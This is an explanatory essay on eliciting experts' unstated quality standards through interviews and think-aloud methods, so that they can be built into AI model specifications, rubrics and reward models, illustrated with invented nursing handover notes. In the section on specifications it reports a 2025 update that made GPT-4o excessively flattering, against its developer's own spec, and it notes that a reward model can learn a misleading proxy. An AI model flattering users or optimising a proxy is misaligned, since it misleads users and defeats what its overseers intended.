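# Eliciting unarticulated expert standards to specify what an AI model should do

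## Standards that experts apply but cannot state

Elicitation is the practice of drawing out a person's knowledge or preferences through a set procedure, such as an interview. It exists because skilled people often cannot explain their skill. Experienced editors, doctors and engineers can tell good work from bad, and often agree with one another, but many struggle to say what makes the difference. An *unarticulated standard* is a quality criterion that an expert applies consistently but has not stated, and may be unable to state. Such standards are a problem for AI developers, who have to specify what a model should do in order to train it, because for much professional work the only people who can recognize good work are experts who cannot explain how they judge it.

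Take an invented example. A hospital wants an AI model to write the notes that one shift of nurses leaves for the next. The senior nurses are the *overseer*, meaning the person or group whose judgement the model's behaviour has to satisfy. Someone asks them what makes a good handover note, and all they say is that it "gives me the picture". So the hospital shows them four notes about the same made-up patient, two days after bowel surgery:

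- Note A: "Heart rate up from 82 to 108 since noon, and she is passing less urine. Watch for fever or a hard belly. Call the surgeons if you see either."
- Note B: "Heart rate 108. Blood pressure 112/70. Temperature 37.4. Oxygen 95%", and so on through every measurement of the shift, with no interpretation.
- Note C: "Heart rate up from 82 to 108 since noon, and she is passing less urine." It has nothing on what to watch for.
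- Note D: three fluent paragraphs about a settled day and a visit from her daughter, ending "recovering as expected, no concerns". This is wrong.

The nurses all pick A immediately, but when asked why, they still can't say much more than "the picture". That phrase doesn't work as an instruction, because D also gives a picture, but a false one.

### How someone can judge without criteria

The usual starting point is a line from *The Tacit Dimension* by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, "we can know more than we can tell", which the philosophy article *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes. His example is that we can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot tell how we do it.

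Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explains how people can use knowledge they cannot state. He distinguishes focal knowing, in which a person attends to a thing, from subsidiary knowing, in which the person relies on it while attending to something else. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the friend and relies on the eyes, the chin and the walk. The person does not attend to those features, so can say little about them afterwards. In the same way, a nurse who reads note A attends to the patient and relies on the wording.

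Some of Polanyi's evidence comes from experiments on what psychologists then called subception. Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. People soon began to anticipate the shock when they saw a shock syllable, but when asked which syllables those were, they named the wrong ones. Their answers sounded confident, and such errors are one reason psychologists distrust self-report. Polanyi notes, however, that people could readily observe such particulars once someone had identified them.

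He contrasts this with an experiment by Hefferline and colleagues, in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch. The twitch was too slight for them to feel, so no interview would have revealed it, and the experimenters had to amplify its electrical trace a million times to register it.

Polanyi also thinks that inspecting the particulars has a drawback. A batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball loses the stroke, and a clue looks different once someone takes it out of its setting. He still thinks analysis deepens understanding if the person then puts the pieces back together. For the hospital, that suggests checking any list of criteria against whole notes, because a criterion that sounds right on its own may not be what the nurses were relying on.

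### Knowledge in the body and knowledge in a community

In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new design of laser, the TEA laser. He found that everyone who managed to copy it had got something crucial from personal contact that written sources did not provide. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins says that for decades he failed to distinguish three things that a newcomer experiences in the same way.

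Relational tacit knowledge is Collins's term for knowledge that is tacit "for no deep reason", because somebody is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the other person needs to know ("mismatched saliences"). Much of what the laser builders passed on was of this kind. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily, like balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013), a review of Collins's book on the subject, reports that Collins locates this knowledge in society and treats the individual as a kind of parasite on society.

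Collins holds that relational and somatic knowledge can both be explained in principle, though the person who explains them may not be the one with the skill. Polanyi gave a formula for riding a bicycle, in which the rider corrects a lean of angle α at speed v by steering into a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α. No human can ride by that formula, but a robot with fast enough reactions might, and Collins concludes that this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all".

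*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this confuses how a cyclist grasps the task with what a robot elsewhere can do, when only the first should determine whether the cyclist's knowledge is tacit. The same objection applies to the lasers. Early builders copied a short top lead from existing designs without knowing that its inductance mattered, so it is unclear in what sense anybody knew it.

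The objection seems right as philosophy, but Collins's view is more useful for someone writing instructions for a machine, because the instructions have to describe the task, even if the expert could never work from them. The laser case also suggests a way to test whether there is a standard to elicit, by changing the feature and seeing if the expert's verdict changes. If the nurses still choose A after someone deletes the line about what to watch for, that line was not part of their standard.

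Collective knowledge is the hardest kind to make explicit. Collins says that nobody can do it "as far as we can foresee", meaning that small steps from present knowledge won't get there, though some future genius might. In his example, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. This is a problem for people writing specifications, because they have to define how good is good enough.

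### Why a criterion is missing, and what to do about it

Collins classifies knowledge by whether anyone could ever put it into words. A developer only needs to know why a particular expert has not supplied a particular criterion. There are three possible reasons, and each has a different remedy.

An expert may know a criterion well but never have had a reason to mention it. Suppose the night nurses read handover notes standing up, on a phone, in under a minute. Everybody on the ward knows this, so nobody tells the developer, and the model writes notes that the nurses don't finish. In such cases the remedy is to ask, and it helps if the person asking knows little enough about the work to ask obvious questions.

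An expert may also be able to state the criterion with help, as with the shock syllables. A nurse who compares A with C may notice, perhaps for the first time, that only A includes what to look out for, though she has relied on that difference for years. She answers a plain question with "the picture", but a structured procedure gets more from her. The main procedures take the expert back through a real incident in detail, record what the expert says while judging, or put contrasting cases side by side.

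Sometimes the expert cannot state the standard at all. Nurses may agree on how worried a note should sound about a heart rate of 108, and on every other example they are shown, without having a rule. They rely on the ward's shared sense of proportion. Asking them more questions will mostly produce invented rules. It makes more sense to collect their judgements and learn from those, or to leave the decision with a nurse.

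These situations are difficult to tell apart in advance. Collins says that the different kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel alike to the person receiving the knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out a related ambiguity in Polanyi's slogan, where "cannot tell" might mean cannot tell at the moment or cannot tell ever. In practice, an elicitor can conclude that an expert cannot state a criterion only after trying to elicit it, and it seems sensible to try the easier remedy first.

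### Two routes to a specification

A *specification* is whatever defines what a model should do, for use in training or testing. Some specifications are public documents. The best known is OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its "formal framework for model behavior". *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow such documents, describes the Model Spec as a set of detailed guidelines, from firm safety limits to subjective traits such as empathy, with examples of compliant and noncompliant responses. A specification can also be a set of numbers inside a trained model, which nobody can read.

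One way to specify what a model should do is to turn the experts' criteria into a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, often with weights, for scoring an output. The hospital might give three points for naming what changed and three for saying what to watch for, and take off five for reassurance that the measurements don't support. Note A then scores 6, C scores 3, B scores 0 and D scores −5. Nurses cannot score a million practice notes, so a language model, called a *judge model*, usually reads each output and applies the rubric.

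Even a good rubric requires interpretation. Polanyi observes that definitions of real things ultimately rely on pointing at instances, and that the listener has to bridge the remaining gap by an intelligent effort. A judge model must bridge the same gap when it decides whether "settled overnight" counts as unsupported reassurance.

The other route doesn't require experts to put their standards into words. In a *pairwise comparison*, a nurse picks the better of two notes without having to give a reason. A *reward model* learns from many such choices to score any note, and training then pushes the note-writing model towards notes that score well. People pick up the norms of their trade in much the same way. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of academics, who learn what their field values partly by watching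 which papers are accepted and which win awards.

Learning from choices lets the nurses pass on a standard they can't put into words, but nobody can easily check which standard the model learned. If the nurses only compared A with B and A with D, a reward model could fit every choice by scoring shorter notes higher. It would then score C, which leaves out the warning, above A.

Anyone can read a written rubric and argue with it, but it leaves out whatever the experts could not put into words. Spangher and colleagues estimate that this missing part accounts for up to about two fifths of experts' shared preference in fields such as peer review and creative writing. They also write that developers improve current models mainly with written constitutions, rubrics and automatic checks. Current practice therefore tends to miss the standards that experts cannot state.

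### The expert-systems precedent

AI developers faced this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when the most promising commercial form of AI was the expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions using stored facts and if-then rules. Getting the rules from the specialist was so much slower than writing the software that engineers called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. *A Multi-Disciplinary Review of Knowledge Acquisition Methods* (Leu and Abbass, 2018) dates knowledge acquisition as a separate discipline to the 1970s. One standard account in the review divides the work into eliciting material from the expert, sorting it, and converting it into a form that a computer can use.

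Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a report for the US Army, explain why eliciting knowledge from experts was so slow. Engineers had to elicit the facts and procedures of each new field from scratch, and the existing manuals were often inadequate. The best experts were busy, and some of the most skilled were not talkative and disliked the process. Expertise also tended to show in rare problems beyond the textbook, which experts are unlikely to mention when asked a general question about how they work. Citing Polanyi, Klein and MacGregor argue that even a full catalogue of rules would not fully explain expertise, just as grammar and vocabulary do not fully explain fluency in a language.

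Much of that list would apply to the hospital unchanged. But an expert system needed every rule written in a formal language, while a present-day model can respond reasonably to a loosely worded principle or a collection of examples.

### Principles and judgement in current specifications

Two leading developers now count on that ability. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new constitution describing the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) weighs clear rules against good judgement. Rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and are harder to talk a model out of, but they fail in situations that nobody foresaw. Anthropic keeps some firm rules for high-stakes cases but generally prefers judgement, and it explains its reasons so that the model could work out the rules for itself. It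 compares this approach to how we treat senior professionals, whom we trust to act on experience rather than follow a checklist.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company made this change because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that the company dropped most of its style rules at the same time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, still reads OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character.

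A model with good judgement probably doesn't need experts to supply the standards that any sensible reader could guess. Askell and colleagues use the term "background desiderata" for implicit standards that a user might not mention even when asked about their goals. For example, a programmer doesn't want the model to switch to another programming language. The nurses' standard is harder to guess. General good sense might well get a model from B to A, but it isn't enough to work out which changes this particular ward's night shift needs to hear about.

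Letting the model guess the standard is also risky. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the new Model Spec warns against following instructions only literally, and equally against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. If the hospital can neither write the standard down nor let the model make one up, it has to find a way to get the standard from the nurses.

Better elicitation would not fix every failure, because a model can also depart from a standard that its developer has written down clearly. *SpecEval* cites the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which went against OpenAI's own Spec, and OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the revised version. But some failures do come from how a specification is written. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the revised Spec is that many of its added examples have overdetermined answers, so they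 don't teach a model or a human reader what to do in a difficult case. A handover specification whose only examples were A and D would have the same fault, because readers need to compare A with C to see what the nurses care about.

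## Interviews about past decisions

The nurses in the hospital example could not say what makes a good handover note in general. They would probably do better with a question about a specific note, because people can remember what happened without having a theory about it. The best-known interview method of this kind is the *critical decision method*. An interviewer takes an expert through one real, difficult incident several times, asking prepared questions, called *probes*, about what the expert noticed and decided. Each probe is designed to elicit one kind of knowledge.

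The method is adapted from the critical incident technique, which the psychologist John Flanagan published in 1954 as a way to analyse jobs through accounts of real events. Gary Klein's research company adapted the technique in the 1980s to study how fire commanders make decisions under time pressure, and also used the method with paramedics, tank platoon leaders and design engineers. Klein and MacGregor describe the method in their 1988 report.

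### How experts decide

The fire commanders rarely reported considering more than one option. They hardly ever described following the textbook procedure for a rational decision, in which a person lists every available action, estimates how likely and how good each outcome would be, and takes the action with the highest expected value. Klein and MacGregor explain the commanders' reports with the *recognition-primed decision model*, in which an expert recognises a situation as typical and acts without comparing options. An expert who recognises a situation also knows which goals are realistic, what ought to happen next, what people usually do, and which cues to watch. A *cue* is any feature of a case that the expert's judgement responds to, whether or not the expert is aware of it.

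In the simplest cases the expert does the usual thing. A commander realises that a fire in a laundry chute has spread through the top floor of an apartment building, and calls a second alarm. With a little more time, the expert imagines the action before ordering it. Sometimes the first idea fails when imagined, and the expert moves on to the next. One commander had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass. He thought of the standard harness and saw that it wouldn't work, rejected a second piece of standard equipment, and then thought of a ladder belt, which he used. He never compared the three options.

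An expert who considered only one option may well make up a comparison when asked why it was better than the alternatives. Klein and MacGregor want questions to fit the way the expert already thinks. They warn that a diagnostician who isn't used to fault trees (diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes) may misrepresent the work if the interviewer insists on one.

The argument is somewhat circular, since much of the evidence for the model comes from interviews of the same kind. Commanders who report only one option may have compared several without noticing, or may have forgotten doing so. They also had minutes or seconds to act, while a nurse reviewing a note usually has longer. Still, the nurses all picked note A immediately, which looks a lot like recognition.

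### Going through one incident

The interviewer has to choose the incident carefully. Klein and MacGregor argue that routine cases reveal little because the expert handles them automatically. Completely novel cases show how a person reasons, but the expert is a novice in them too. The useful incidents lie in between, where a less experienced person might have failed. The expert's own mistakes are also useful. Klein and MacGregor prefer incidents from the previous three months, though they found that people seemed to remember serious ones well after a year or more.

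One fire chief told interviewers about a tanker truck that had overturned and caught fire 18 months earlier, on a highway ramp during the morning rush hour. The truck was carrying a full load of jet fuel, and a second tanker stood about fifty feet behind it. He had never dealt with a tanker fire.

The expert first tells the whole story with as little interruption as possible. Klein and MacGregor found that this established the interviewer as a listener and made people more cooperative. It also shows what the expert thinks is important, before any question has suggested an answer.

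The interviewer and the expert then build a timeline together. The order of events and the gaps between them matter more than clock times, and the interviewer can sometimes check the details against an official incident report. Going over the same events again from another point in time tends to bring back more detail, as researchers had already found with eyewitnesses. Klein and MacGregor almost always let the expert draw a map as well.

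Next, the interviewer looks along the timeline for moments when the expert's understanding of the situation changed. When the chief arrived, he was relieved to see that the tank had split lengthwise, because a tank broken in half would have been more likely to explode. Later, with two foam units at work, he felt things were mostly under control. Then a storm sewer behind him blew up. Burning fuel had got into the sewers, and he realised he could no longer direct the response alone. He called another alarm and put the next chief who arrived in charge of the sewers. An interviewer would ask what he noticed at each of these moments, what he took it to mean, and how his goals changed.

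The interviewer then turns to the decision points, where someone could have acted differently. The chief, for example, would not let his crews advance until streams of water were in place to protect them. The interviewer asks which other actions he considered, and what a less experienced officer might have done. The second question probably works better for an expert who saw only one option, because people who can't explain their own choice can often describe a beginner's mistake.

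### The eight probes

The table lists the types of probe in Klein and MacGregor's report, with examples from their early studies.

| Probe | What it draws out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The actions that were possible, and any rule for choosing | Whether to make a rescue with a harness, a strap or a ladder belt |
| Cues | What the expert saw, heard or smelled | The colour of smoke, which indicates the heat of a fire |
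| Causal factors | How the expert thinks the situation works | How builders made a roof, which affects whether crews can stand on it |
| Goal shifts | The point at which the expert saw the situation in a new way | The fire is too advanced to put out, so the crew must evacuate the residents |
| Analogues | Earlier cases that the expert drew on | A billboard once fell into the street when its supports burned, so the commander moved the crowd back |
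| Errors | Knowledge that the person lacked or failed to use | A cadet placed a tank badly because he couldn't tell what the enemy could see |
| Hypotheticals | What the expert expected to happen otherwise | What a wildfire might have done if the crew had not acted |
| Desired data | Information that the expert wanted and didn't have | More exact positions of enemy and friendly forces |

Klein and MacGregor use different probes for different jobs. Paramedics can recognise a heart attack partly by how the patient looks, so the interviewers asked them a lot about perception. They asked data analysts and information-systems staff about concepts and typical cases instead. Handover notes are closer to the analysts' work, though the nurse still relies on cues in the text, such as a missing number or an oddly cheerful sentence.

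Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, provides a shorter version for people who don't have two hours. The interviewer asks about the expert's most recent problem, builds and corrects a timeline of it, and then goes through the timeline asking what information and knowledge the expert used. Hoffman recommends this version mainly for learning about a field and building rapport with the expert. He also lists questions for eliciting examples of expertise, such as a time when the expert's judgement differed from what the data suggested.

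Interviewers hope to find useful rules that are unlikely to appear in an official procedure. In one of Hoffman's examples, a weather forecaster predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting how many floors of the buildings she could see. If she couldn't see the tenth floor by ten in the morning, pilots would not take off until after lunch.

### What the interviews have found

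The best-known evidence comes from neonatal intensive care, where experienced nurses sometimes suspect that a baby is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, without being able to say why. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) interviewed such nurses using the critical decision method, which yielded more information than ordinary interviews. The researchers used the results to write a guide to recognising sepsis, which included some cues missing from the literature of the time.

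The interviews with nurses produced cues that nobody had published. This is a stronger result than the amount of material they produced, because an interview with more questions tends to produce more material, whatever its quality. Testing whether each cue predicts sepsis requires patient records.

*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) reports a similar study of necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease of small newborns. Its early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature gut. The interviewers spoke with 14 highly experienced nurses and five less experienced ones from three hospitals, in sessions of one and a half to two hours. They asked each nurse for a case in which she had correctly suspected the disease, then for a false alarm, and then for a case that she had missed or mistaken for something else.

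Militello divided the incidents at every point where the nurse's assessment changed, which gave 117 segments. For each one she recorded the cues, how worried the nurse was, whether the nurse suspected the disease, and what the nurse did. The textbooks mostly listed the signs without separating early from late ones. The nurses' accounts gave enough detail for a set of graded rules:

- One or two early bowel signs, such as a swelling abdomen, make an experienced nurse suspicious, and she starts looking for more.
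- Two or more early bowel signs together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, usually lead her to tell a doctor or the charge nurse.
- Any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, means that she calls the doctor immediately.

This is already close to a specification. It also shows that the same early sign matters more when signs of infection accompany it, which a plain list of criteria would lose. A rubric with fixed points for each criterion can't capture that unless someone adds the combination.

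Militello was surprised to find few differences between the experienced nurses and the others. She suggests that the less experienced group had too much experience, since everyone in it had been nursing for at least two years. The lack of differences weakens the study as evidence about expertise, but it matters less to a hospital that wants a specification, because a standard can be worth writing down even if every nurse learns it by the second year.

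Other studies have used the method to collect cues on a larger scale. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* reports interviews with thirty experienced firefighters in the UK and Nigeria. The interviews produced 41 cues in five groups, including cues about safety and the nature of the problem. The nursing research is fairly thin. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, a review, found 11 articles from eight studies. Also, much of the early evidence comes from Klein's company, where both Crandall and Militello worked.

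### Asking about an output

All these studies examined how an expert handles a situation. The developer of a note-writing model wants to know what makes a note acceptable, so the interviews need to cover cases where the expert rejected an output that looked acceptable or accepted one that looked poor. Forum AI, a company that evaluates models with experts' help, uses an adapted form of these interviews.

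Militello's three requests work well here too. The interviewer can ask for a note the nurse rightly distrusted, one she distrusted for no good reason, and one she passed and later regretted passing. Her false alarms are useful because they show which apparent faults don't matter. If a two-line note with bad grammar turned out to be good, the rubric shouldn't reward polish.

Suppose the hospital is running a trial in which the model drafts the notes and a senior nurse signs them. She signed note D, the fluent one that ended "recovering as expected, no concerns", and withdrew it ten minutes later. The interviewer asks her to describe what happened. She says that it was the end of a long shift, the note read well, and she had already opened the next patient's note when something bothered her. She went back, looked at the chart and saw the heart rate.

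They put this on a timeline, and the interviewer asks what was bothering her the moment before she looked at the chart. "It was too smooth," she says. That is no more useful than "the picture", so the interviewer asks what was on the screen. After some thought, she says the note had no numbers. The interviewer asks what she had expected to see, and she says that two days after bowel surgery, you expect heart rate, urine and something about the belly.

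The interviewer asks what a newly qualified nurse would have done with the note. "Signed it," she says. "It sounds like somebody who's been here for years." The interviewer then asks whether the note would have been better if it had given a heart rate of 108 and still said "no concerns". She says it would have been worse, because it would mean that somebody had seen the number and dismissed it. Asked about the same note if the patient really had been fine, she hesitates, then says she would still have sent it back, because the night nurse couldn't have known that from the note.

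The last answer alone made the interview worthwhile. The hospital's rubric takes off five points for reassurance that the measurements don't support. If the patient had been well, note D would have lost nothing under that rule, yet this nurse would have rejected it. She seems to also require that a note saying all is well give the measurements that show it. Her answer about the new nurse is also a warning, because a judge model might mistake the confident tone for experience too.

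A fire chief interviewed about a past decision can only guess what would have happened if he had acted differently. When an expert answers a hypothetical question about a model's output, the interviewer can test her answer immediately by changing the output. For example, the interviewer can add the day's measurements to a note about an imagined healthy patient and ask the clinician to judge it again.

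However, the conversation can easily drift. A nurse reading a note is thinking about the patient, so she will tend to explain how to look after someone with a heart rate of 108. The interviewer has to keep bringing her back to what the note included or left out. It is also better to choose outputs that the expert rejected before anyone knew the outcome. If the patient had gone back to surgery that night, every fault in note D would look obvious in hindsight, including faults that nobody had noticed or minded at the time.

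Each interview gives one nurse's reasons for one verdict, so its results are only candidates for the specification. Other nurses may disagree with her about the numbers, and she may not follow the rule herself in later cases.

### Memory, interviewers and cost

The method relies on memory, and people remember vivid and recent events more easily than ordinary ones. Klein and MacGregor acknowledge that this affects which incidents an expert describes, and they also look for unusual cases on purpose. This is a serious bias for a specification, because most of a model's outputs are ordinary. If the hospital built its rubric from its nurses' worst nights, the model could fill every note with warnings.

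A developer can avoid part of this problem because the model's outputs are on file. The interviewer can take rejected notes from the last week's records instead of asking the nurse which ones she remembers. She can reread each note, so she only has to recall what she thought of it. That may still be difficult after a few days, and she may form a new opinion as she rereads and report it as her old one.

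Interviews may fail to elicit some knowledge. Klein and MacGregor say that cues were particularly hard to obtain for decisions that experts made by recognition, and easier when the experts had time to deliberate. This is a problem because they designed the method to study fast recognition. The probes make an expert more likely to notice a cue, but the cue she names may not be the one she used, and experts' explanations of their own judgements are often wrong.

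Much also depends on the interviewer. Klein and MacGregor supply a checklist of probes but advise interviewers to know it thoroughly and judge when to use each one. They also cite research finding that people are poor at noticing what is missing from a framework they are given. If the interviewer never asks about tone, the nurse may not realise that the list of criteria omits it. In the interview about note D, it was the interviewer who thought of the healthy patient, and another interviewer might not have.

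*Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists questionable reliability among the parent technique's disadvantages. Militello measured one kind of reliability, the agreement between two people who independently coded about a fifth of the segments. She used kappa, a statistic on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.81 for both the cues and the nurse's level of concern, 0.74 for whether the nurse suspected the disease, and only 0.50 for what the nurse did. So two readers of the same transcript mostly found the same cues. The figures don't measure whether a different interviewer would have obtained the same cues, or whether the nurse would have told the same story a month later.

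Klein and MacGregor's report gives weaker evidence on accuracy. They say almost everyone who read the finished account of their own work was pleased with its accuracy. This suggests the accounts got the facts of the incidents right, but people can also be pleased with an account that makes their reasoning look better than it was.

AHRQ's guide adds that people may be reluctant to take part when someone may scrutinise their performance. For example, a nurse who signed note D has a reason to talk about a different note. Klein and MacGregor often met suspicion at first, but it turned into curiosity and then pride. Some people they had not planned to interview came forward because they wanted a record of their own expertise.

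The time required is easier to estimate. Militello's 19 interviews add up to between 28 and 38 hours of nurses' time for one disease, not counting transcription and coding. A hospital might accept that for handover notes, where a mistake can kill someone and the same specification will apply to thousands of notes. It would be hard to justify for every task that a general-purpose model performs.

### Using a language model instead

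A language model could do some of this work, such as asking a nurse the questions in Hoffman's template at any hour and writing up the answers. It would be harder to automate the judgement that Klein and MacGregor leave to the interviewer, such as noticing that "too smooth" isn't yet an answer, or thinking of the patient who was really fine. A fair test would have a model and a skilled human interview the same experts, then check which set of criteria better predicts the experts' verdicts on new outputs.

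A more radical approach skips the interview. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) argues that existing methods have problems with quality and scale because people have to elicit, analyse and organise the knowledge. The researchers instead have language models infer the decision process from examples of what experts did and write it out as concrete steps that a novice can follow. They report that this can uncover tacit knowledge and help pass it on to novices.

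For the hospital, that would mean giving a model a large set of notes that the nurses accepted or rejected and asking it what the nurses seem to care about. This would save many hours and wouldn't rely on anyone's memory. But Klein and MacGregor raise a problem with older statistical models of expert judgement that also applies here: a model can predict an expert's decisions well without working the way the expert thinks. If the nurses happened to reject every note that mentioned a visitor, as note D did, the model might infer a rule to leave out visitors. A nurse could spot that mistake in a minute, so it would make sense to show her the inferred rules and spend the interview on the ones that surprise her.

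## Thinking aloud while judging

An interview about note D depends on what the nurse remembers of an earlier decision. A researcher can avoid that problem by asking her to voice her thoughts, without explaining them, while she decides. The record of what she says is called a *think-aloud protocol*. Psychologists used the method to study how people solve puzzles and choose chess moves, and it soon spread to more practical work. *The Think Aloud Method* (van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg, 1994) covers its use in building knowledge-based systems. *A Description of Think Aloud Method and Protocol Analysis* (Fonteyn, Kuipers and Grobe, 1993), written mainly for health researchers, describes how it can show which information people concentrate on and how they use it.

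### What people can report

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists distrusted what people said about their own thinking. In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour no more accurately than an onlooker would. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that some reports are much better than others, and that we can predict which ones from what the person was attending to.

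In their account, short-term memory holds the few items, perhaps four, that a person is attending to. People can voice those items directly. They have to retrieve older thoughts from long-term memory, and may fail or retrieve the wrong thing. If they never attended to something, they can only infer it. For example, someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head passes through intermediate results, such as 315, and can say them out loud. Someone who adds 3 and 4 just gets 7 and has no steps to report.

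Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalisation by how much work a person has to do before speaking:

- **Level 1:** The thought is already in words, so the person only has to say it. A nurse reads "no concerns" and mutters "no concerns".
- **Level 2:** The thought is not in words, and the person has to find some. The nurse pictures a swollen belly and says "belly". This may slow her down, but it shouldn't change what she thinks next.
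- **Level 3:** The person has to do something extra with the thought, such as pick out only thoughts of a certain type or supply a reason. A nurse who has to say why she dislikes note D must stop reading and work out an answer.

The experiments that Ericsson and Simon review mostly fit this. In Karpf's experiment, 40 people thought aloud while working out which feature distinguished pairs of letters. They solved about as many problems as 20 people who worked silently, but took about 50% longer. Gagné and Smith asked people to give a reason for each move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Those people solved it in fewer moves and then did better on a harder version. Asking for reasons is therefore useful for teaching the puzzle, but not for studying how people solve it when nobody asks for reasons.

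The study closest to the hospital's problem is Baranowski's, in which psychologists made two rounds of clinical judgements. In the second round, some of them had to talk while a researcher asked for more explanation. Baranowski compared the two rounds using a statistical formula based on the cues and found that they matched less well for these psychologists than for those who stayed silent. Explaining seems to have changed how much weight the psychologists gave to each cue. They also took two or three times as long.

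The practical rule is therefore to ask the expert to say what comes to mind, and to leave any questions about why until she has given her verdict.

### Running a session

Thinking aloud would be difficult on a working ward. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) point out that a doctor who voiced every possible diagnosis would frighten the patient. They recommend reproducing the task somewhere quiet, as the psychologist Adriaan de Groot did when he gave chess players positions from unfamiliar games and asked them for the best move. The hospital could give a nurse realistic notes and ask her to accept each one or send it back, as she would at the start of a shift.

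The researcher reads the instructions from a script. *Think Aloud Design Kit* (Vaniea, 2024) recommends reading it word for word, because it is easy to bias people by accident. The nurse then does a warm-up task, because most people assume that they should explain themselves to a listener. Ericsson and Simon suggest multiplying 24 by 36 aloud. Someone doing this properly says fragments like "carry the 2" and "one forty four". If the nurse says "well, what I normally do with these is…", she is explaining and needs more practice.

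When the expert goes quiet, the researcher prompts her with a neutral phrase such as "keep talking". Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, used "Please tell me what you are thinking", and after a full training session they needed it only about once in 50 problems. They advise training people well and prompting them as little as possible. A question like "what do you think of the tone?" would be worse than an interruption, because it would make her think about the tone. Ericsson and Simon argue that an unprompted remark is stronger evidence than a "yes" to a direct question, since a person can say yes without remembering anything.

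The researcher then transcribes the recording, including hesitations, and divides it into segments that each contain one thought. Coders label every segment, ideally two working independently, as in Militello's study. The labels depend on the purpose. Russo and colleagues wanted to compare kinds of mental steps, so they separated perceptions, early inferences, later inferences and remarks about strategy. For a specification, separating remarks about the patient from remarks about the note is more useful.

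### A nurse reads two notes

Suppose a senior nurse who has never seen the hospital's four notes reads A and then D. She knows only that the patient had bowel surgery two days ago. Her invented transcript might look like this:

| Note | What she says | Label | Use in the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Eighty-two, one-oh-eight… since noon." | Reads a cue | Possible criterion: give the earlier value and the time of the change |
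| A | "Dry? Or a leak." | Thinks about the patient | None, because this is medical knowledge |
| A | "Hard belly, yes. Surgeons. Fine." | Approves of the note | Possible criterion: say what to watch for and whom to call |
| A | "So, her first." | Plans what to do | Possible criterion: let the reader judge how soon to see the patient |
| D | "Settled… daughter came, that's nice." | Reads on | None, but she doesn't object to the visitor |
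| D | "Okay… okay… where's her pulse?" | Looks for something missing | Possible criterion: include the key measurements |
| D | "'As expected.' Says who?" | Objects to the note | Unclear |
| D | "No. Back." | Gives her verdict | None |

The most useful remark is "So, her first." A night nurse with eight patients uses the notes to decide whom to visit first, and nothing in the hospital's draft rubric covers that. She might never have mentioned it in an interview about a single bad note, because the question only comes up when she is about to start work.

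"Says who?" is harder to use. She may want measurements that support the reassurance, or she may want to know whether a surgeon has examined the patient. A note could meet one of these criteria and fail the other. The researcher can ask her which she meant after she gives her verdict, but should label the answer as an explanation, because she may be working out what she meant for the first time.

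Her remark about the daughter is weak evidence against a rule to leave out visitors. She may also have read "since noon" aloud only because it was in the note, so the hospital should test note A without those words.

### Whether talking changes the judgement

A method is *reactive* if using it changes what it is supposed to measure. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked with people who worked silently. They couldn't distinguish the effect of thinking aloud on performance from zero (r = –.03). Asking people for explanations did change their performance, generally for the better. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, a review of the wider literature, accepts this result but notes evidence that reactivity may depend on the task.

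Russo and colleagues had also found, in 1989, that the effect of thinking aloud depends on the type of problem. They gave 24 students four types and compared accuracy with and without thinking aloud. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the students chose the better of two gambles, such as a 32% chance of $6.90 or a 54% chance of $4.30. It lowered accuracy by 14 points when they added three three-digit numbers in their heads. It made no reliable difference on anagrams or on Raven's matrices, a test of visual patterns.

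Ericsson and Simon's theory was a poor guide to which tasks thinking aloud would affect. It correctly suggested that mental addition might suffer, because talking competes with remembering partial sums. But thinking aloud also affected performance on the gambles, which should have been safe according to the theory, and it didn't affect performance on the visual patterns, which had looked risky. Russo and colleagues conclude that a researcher has to test for reactivity in each new task instead of relying on the theory.

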